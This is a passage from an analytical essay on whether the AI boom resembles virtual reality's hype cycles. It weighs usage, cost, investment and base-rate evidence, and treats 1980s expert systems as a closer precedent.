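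A more serious difficulty is that people may use a chatbot heavily when it is free or cheap but much less at a price that covers its costs. Jenson wrote in 2025 that running language models cost far more than companies were charging for them. If that is still true, some of today's use depends on investors' money, and the demand that Karpf treats as settled depends partly on the finances he doubts. Demand can also be strong for one AI product and weak for another. When companies add AI to products whose users never asked for it, they may be repeating the Field of Dreams fallacy on a smaller scale.

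Karpf has since moved further from the metaverse comparison. In an interview with Riley (2026) in *Back to the Futurity*, he said he finished the core manuscript of his book on Silicon Valley in January 2026, when AI's effect on coding was only beginning to show. By November AI had impressed mathematicians too, and he admitted that it kept surprising him. Someone can therefore be right about VR's customers and still underestimate AI's abilities. Even so, Karpf called the industry's stories about the future "obviously false" and expected a crash at least as bad as the 2008 financial crisis. He now draws his comparison from the dot-com crash, when investors lost fortunes on an internet that turned out to matter a great deal.

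Papagiannakis also thinks the comparison is weak, but for a different reason. He calls treating the two as the same kind of bubble "an analytical error" because he thinks their cycles have different causes. He argues that VR's cycles follow hardware, since VR can't succeed until screens, optics and chips are good enough. AI's cycles, he says, follow funding and credibility, beginning when researchers make bold claims for a method and ending when backers stop believing them.

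Much of his own evidence blurs this distinction. One of the AI slumps in his timeline began with a change in hardware in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations wiped out the market for specialised AI computers. AI also revived in 2012 partly because researchers could use consumer graphics chips, which helped revive VR that year too. VR, in turn, depended on credibility when Facebook bought Oculus, which did not yet have a consumer product. The distinction is more useful for explaining what held each technology back in the 1990s. VR needed better displays and faster graphics, while AI needed an alternative to writing down knowledge by hand, and progress on either problem did little for the other.

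### Lanier on AI

Jaron Lanier, the co-founder of VPL, has criticised AI hype for years. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) complained that researchers overpromise every few years, disappoint their backers and bring on an AI winter, in which start-ups fail and people lose their careers. He wished somebody could stop the cycle. His examples of overpromises included a machine that could hold a full conversation. That promise looks premature rather than false, since ChatGPT arrived eight years later.

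Lanier now works at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and he doesn't dismiss AI. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026), he called AI itself useful but criticized the culture, economics and politics around it. He objects to treating AI as an "alien angel" that will save or destroy humanity. He prefers to see it as a very large collaboration among the people whose writing the models learn from, and he wants those people to get credit.

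Lanier's more recent warning compares AI with social media, not VR. He doubts that AI will bring the abundance its makers promise and fears that they are building another addictive product, according to 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of foreign press reports. Like Karpf, he worries about a technology that people use too much, a problem VR never had.

### How the choice of comparison shapes the answer

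In the short post *In its larval state* (2026), the marketing writer Seth Godin asks whether AI is more like the web and email or more like VR headsets. He first recalls two things from about 30 years ago that most people ignored: an interview in which the writer Cory Doctorow described an early vision of the internet, and Godin's own article on the future of email marketing. Godin calls AI "larval" and warns that people who avoid gaining experience with it are making a bet about the future.

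Godin leads readers toward one answer before he asks the question. Both of his stories are about sceptics who turned out to be wrong, and a larva by definition grows into something else. A writer who began with Virtuality's unsold arcade machines could use the same question to lead readers to the opposite answer. To choose between the comparisons, readers need facts about AI itself, such as how often people use it and what they will pay, and once they have those facts the comparison adds little.

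The web and VR aren't the only possible analogies for AI. In Jenson's history, mobile phones resemble both. Early phones with internet access had tiny displays and failed badly, the first iPhone was slow and had few apps, and the market took off only around 2009. Even if AI is like the web, it wouldn't necessarily be a good investment, because many people who bet on the web in 1999 were right about the technology and still lost their money.

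## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

### Use and demand

Karpf's main reason for rejecting the comparison, that people kept using AI but not VR, has held up well. In early December 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 monthly users ten months after it opened. Comparing those totals directly is unfair to VR, since anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free, while early visitors to Horizon Worlds needed a headset. Subscriptions are a better test of continued use because a subscriber who loses interest can cancel, whereas a headset buyer has already paid even if they stop using the device.

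OpenAI's total doesn't show how fast its paying base is growing, though, because the 50 million subscribers it reported in February were all on consumer plans, and the new figure includes business plans.

Surveys give a better idea of repeat use. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that in February 2026, 24% of US adults used chatbots daily and 51% didn't use them at all, so about half of users used them every day. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) put weekly use at 50% in April, while Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2026) reported a rise from 52% in February to 65% in May. Edison's February figure is higher than the 49% Pew found using chatbots at all that month, so its May figure may also be too high. VR never reached even the lowest of these levels of regular use.

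Use at work is less intensive. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* reports a February survey of 23,717 US employees in which 50% used AI in their jobs, up from 21% in mid-2023, but only 13% used it daily. It also cites a separate survey in which more than 80% of companies using AI had yet to see productivity gains from lower costs or better use of staff.

The comparison with VR works best for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Gartner (2026) found in October that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, although more than 60% expected to within two years. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control. Many of VPL's customers also bought VR as an experiment.

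Gartner's cancellation figure is a forecast, and a company that cancels one project may start another. Many companies have already given up on generative AI projects while the public kept adopting the technology. In 2025 S&P Global found that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their generative AI pilots, up from 17% a year earlier, according to Quagliotto's Economist article *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time and has since gained another 400 million.

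Figures for business adoption of AI also depend heavily on the question asked. In 2024 the US Census Bureau found that 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). Stanford's AI Index for the same year, quoted by Senator (2026) in *Implications for AI Research*, found that 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function. Market figures for VR in the 1990s varied for the same reason, so a forecast of AI adoption means little unless it defines AI use.

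### Technical limits

Papagiannakis says VR had to wait for better screens, optics and chips, but those improvements didn't give most people a regular use for a headset. AI already has plenty of uses, and its measured abilities are still rising. For example, its pictures have become more convincing, which was an old problem for VR. US adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an AI image generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, little better than guessing, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings.

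AI is also getting cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

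The 13-fold figure is an average over very different cases, and the rate of decline is much less certain than the decline itself. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another.

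Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in price. This is a fair objection to the price level, but a weaker one to the trend. If a company always charged a third of its costs, its prices would be low but would fall only as fast as its costs. For subsidies to explain a 13-fold annual fall, they would have to cover a rapidly growing share of the cost every year.

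Falling costs didn't create a mass market for VR, but they matter more for AI because people already use it and each use becomes cheaper to provide.

Reliability has improved less than test scores suggest. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees. Gartner found that companies now worry less about what generative AI can do than about whether applications work reliably and repay their cost.

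This affects agents most because errors build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, it will finish a ten-step task without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A company must then pay for repeated attempts and for people to check the results. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the full cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score. If that reader is right, Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects would make sense.

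### Money

The sums involved in AI are far larger than those in 1990s VR, an industry worth $110 million by one estimate. Meta's losses are closer in scale, with Reality Labs losing $12.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

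OpenAI also had far more revenue than Reality Labs to set against its losses. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report, put the third-quarter revenue of OpenAI's rival Anthropic at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. That implies about $10 billion for OpenAI, which therefore spent roughly $2.35 for each dollar of revenue, compared with nearly $10 at Reality Labs in 2025. Anthropic's position looks stronger than either, since it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, well under its revenue, although it had other costs.

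Rapid growth could close OpenAI's gap, but its growth has stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations. Fortune reported this on 4 December, citing the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources, in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue is an informal measure that usually extrapolates a short period's revenue to 12 months. OpenAI wouldn't tell Fortune how it calculates its figure.

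OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and it has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. A source told Fortune that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the current rate, so OpenAI isn't close to running out of cash, as VPL did.

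Two flat months after a quarter of nearly 50% growth are weak evidence that demand for AI has peaked, and better evidence that customers will leave a supplier whose product disappoints them. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of customers' API spending on AI models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. Rival models from Google and Anthropic were selling well at the time.

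A useful technology can ruin its investors if competition passes most of the benefit to customers through lower prices. If the price of a task falls 13-fold in a year, sellers need 13 times as much of that work to keep the same revenue from it, unless customers switch to more expensive models.

Investors can also build more than anyone needs, or pay too much for a business that does well. Suppose someone buys shares at 100 times a company's annual earnings. If earnings triple but the shares then sell for only 20 times earnings, the investment is worth 60% of what the buyer paid.

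In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh gives real cases of successful technologies disappointing investors. Railways transformed the United States in the late 19th century, but European investors financed far too many of them, and J.P. Morgan made a fortune in the 1880s by combining the struggling companies cheaply. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its sales and profits are now higher, but it is no longer in the top 50. Haigh concludes that AI's investors "will surely be disappointed" even if the technology lives up to the hype. "Surely" is too strong, since some investors buy early or choose the right company. Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offer price on 4 December, though after only about two weeks of trading.

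Haigh also sees in the AI boom the same fads and groupthink that led Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft and Apple to bet on VR. That may well be true of the investors, but Meta could pay for its bet out of advertising profits, while AI companies rely much more on outside money. A disappointment at one AI company can also quickly hurt others. On the day of Fortune's report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the day before had also unsettled investors.

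### Base rates

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany used Gartner's annual hype cycle charts, starting with the first in 1995, to trace what became of heavily promoted technologies. Object-oriented programming had become so common that nobody remarked on it, "emergent computing" had vanished, and speech recognition had taken decades longer to mature than Gartner expected. He concluded that an alarming number of technology trends were "flashes in the pan".

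The Economist extended his work in 2024 with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It found that perhaps a fifth of technologies went through the whole cycle and reached wide use. It estimated that six in ten technologies that fell into the trough of disillusionment did not recover.

These figures have different denominators. If both describe the same set of technologies, about half entered the trough, and two-fifths of those, or a fifth of the total, came out again. The other half includes technologies that succeeded without a trough; The Economist's examples are cloud computing, solar power and social media. A fifth is therefore not the share of new technologies that succeed.

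The data has serious limits. Gartner decides which technologies to chart and where to place them, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that such data was "vibe-based". For example, Gartner (2024) placed generative AI past the peak of inflated expectations in August 2024, and in 2025 one of its analysts said company bosses were sliding into the trough of disillusionment. Yet Senator, a veteran of AI research, wrote in a paper published in 2026 that generative AI was "just approaching the peak".

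Renaming also makes technologies harder to count. If a chart drops "virtual worlds" and later adds "metaverse", a researcher could count one failure and one new technology, or a single idea that lasted. The result depends on the count's end date as well. VR would have looked like a permanent failure in 2005, a recovery in 2016 and something in between today. The Economist allowed for this by saying that some technologies had not come back "yet".

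A base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about a particular technology should change it. The following example is illustrative. Suppose generative AI is in the trough, and use The Economist's figures to give it a 40% chance of recovering. Suppose also that the current evidence of heavy, repeated use is five times likelier for a technology that will last than for one that won't. Bayes' rule then gives:

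1. A 40% chance is odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67.
2. Multiplying by five gives odds of about 3.33.
3. Dividing 3.33 by 4.33 turns the odds back into a probability of about 77%.

The factor of five is an assumption. Measuring it would require comparing how much people used many technologies during the trough, including both those that survived and those that didn't. The table gives the results for other factors and for a more pessimistic starting estimate of 20%.

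| How many times likelier the evidence is if the technology will last | Result from a 40% start | Result from a 20% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 57% | 33% |
| 5 | 77% | 56% |
| 10 | 87% | 71% |

VR would get a factor below one, because its weak use is what people would expect of a technology that won't last. Someone who starts at 40% for both technologies can therefore end up hopeful about AI and doubtful about VR. However, it would be a mistake to apply the factor of five separately for ChatGPT's weekly users, its subscribers and the surveys, because they largely measure the same thing.

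The 77% in this example is the probability of lasting, widespread use, not of AI matching human researchers by some date or of OpenAI's shareholders making money.

### Expert systems as a closer precedent

AI's own boom and bust in expert systems may be a better guide than VR. Researchers and companies built these rule-based programs for tasks such as diagnosing disease or choosing parts for a computer order. By 1985 investment had reached about $1 billion a year, according to Senator, and IBM, General Electric and General Motors were building systems for their own use. The boom ended in the late 1980s, and none of the best-known specialist companies survives.

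Senator gives several reasons. The systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. They couldn't learn, and experts had to write and maintain every rule at great expense. They also tended to solve only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed illness saved doctors little time, because diagnosis takes little of their day.

People find AI useful in 2026 but can't fully trust it, because models still make mistakes that careful employees wouldn't. The history of VR offers little insight into that problem. Many companies have also adopted AI without becoming measurably more productive. Expert systems are a better precedent for both problems because they were also sold to businesses as software that could do skilled work.

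But language models learn from huge amounts of text, which removes the main bottleneck of the 1980s, when people had to write down a system's knowledge rule by rule. Their audience is also much wider than that of expert systems, which never had anything like a billion users. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, about 250 times the 1985 figure before adjusting for inflation. That money buys more time and talent to solve the technology's problems, but it would also make a collapse much more costly.

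Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", funding disappears, as it did for expert systems. In "realism", the boom subsides slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did after its crash. Senator expects and hopes for something like realism, with language models becoming one tool among many. Expert systems partly ended up that way too, when Oracle and other database makers built rule-processing into their products.

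Expert systems are therefore a better comparison than virtual reality for how businesses might become disappointed with AI. But they are only one case, which is too few to calculate a base rate, and the limits of hand-written rules are weak evidence about the limits of models that learn.

### Four claims about AI

People who cite VR's record often run together four claims about AI, and the record doesn't bear equally on all of them.

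VR is a limited warning about whether AI investment will pay off. Meta lost about $100 billion on Reality Labs without building a business of anything like that size, so a rich company's confidence is not good evidence of future profits. But Reality Labs lacked customers, while AI's investors are more likely to lose money by overpaying for companies that have plenty of them. Railways and the dot-com boom are better precedents for that.

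The VR comparison casts more doubt on claims that people or businesses will widely adopt AI by a given date. Gartner and Zuckerberg both expected people to take up virtual worlds or VR much sooner than they did. Similar caution applies to the 60% of organisations that expect to deploy agents within two years, since that figure measures intentions. VR's history gives no reason to doubt adoption that has already happened, such as daily chatbot use by a quarter of US adults.

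VR's record has almost no bearing on what AI will be able to do by a given date, because a technology's ability and its adoption don't always advance together. AI could reach a predicted level of ability years before companies work out how to use it, or it could gain another billion users without reaching that level. Tests of AI systems and the pace of their improvement are much better evidence.

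The weakest claim is that AI's success is inevitable, since enthusiastic experts, rich backers and decades of technical progress didn't guarantee success for VR. Strong evidence of use can make lasting adoption likely, but even multiplying the odds by ten in the example above leaves a 13% chance of failure.
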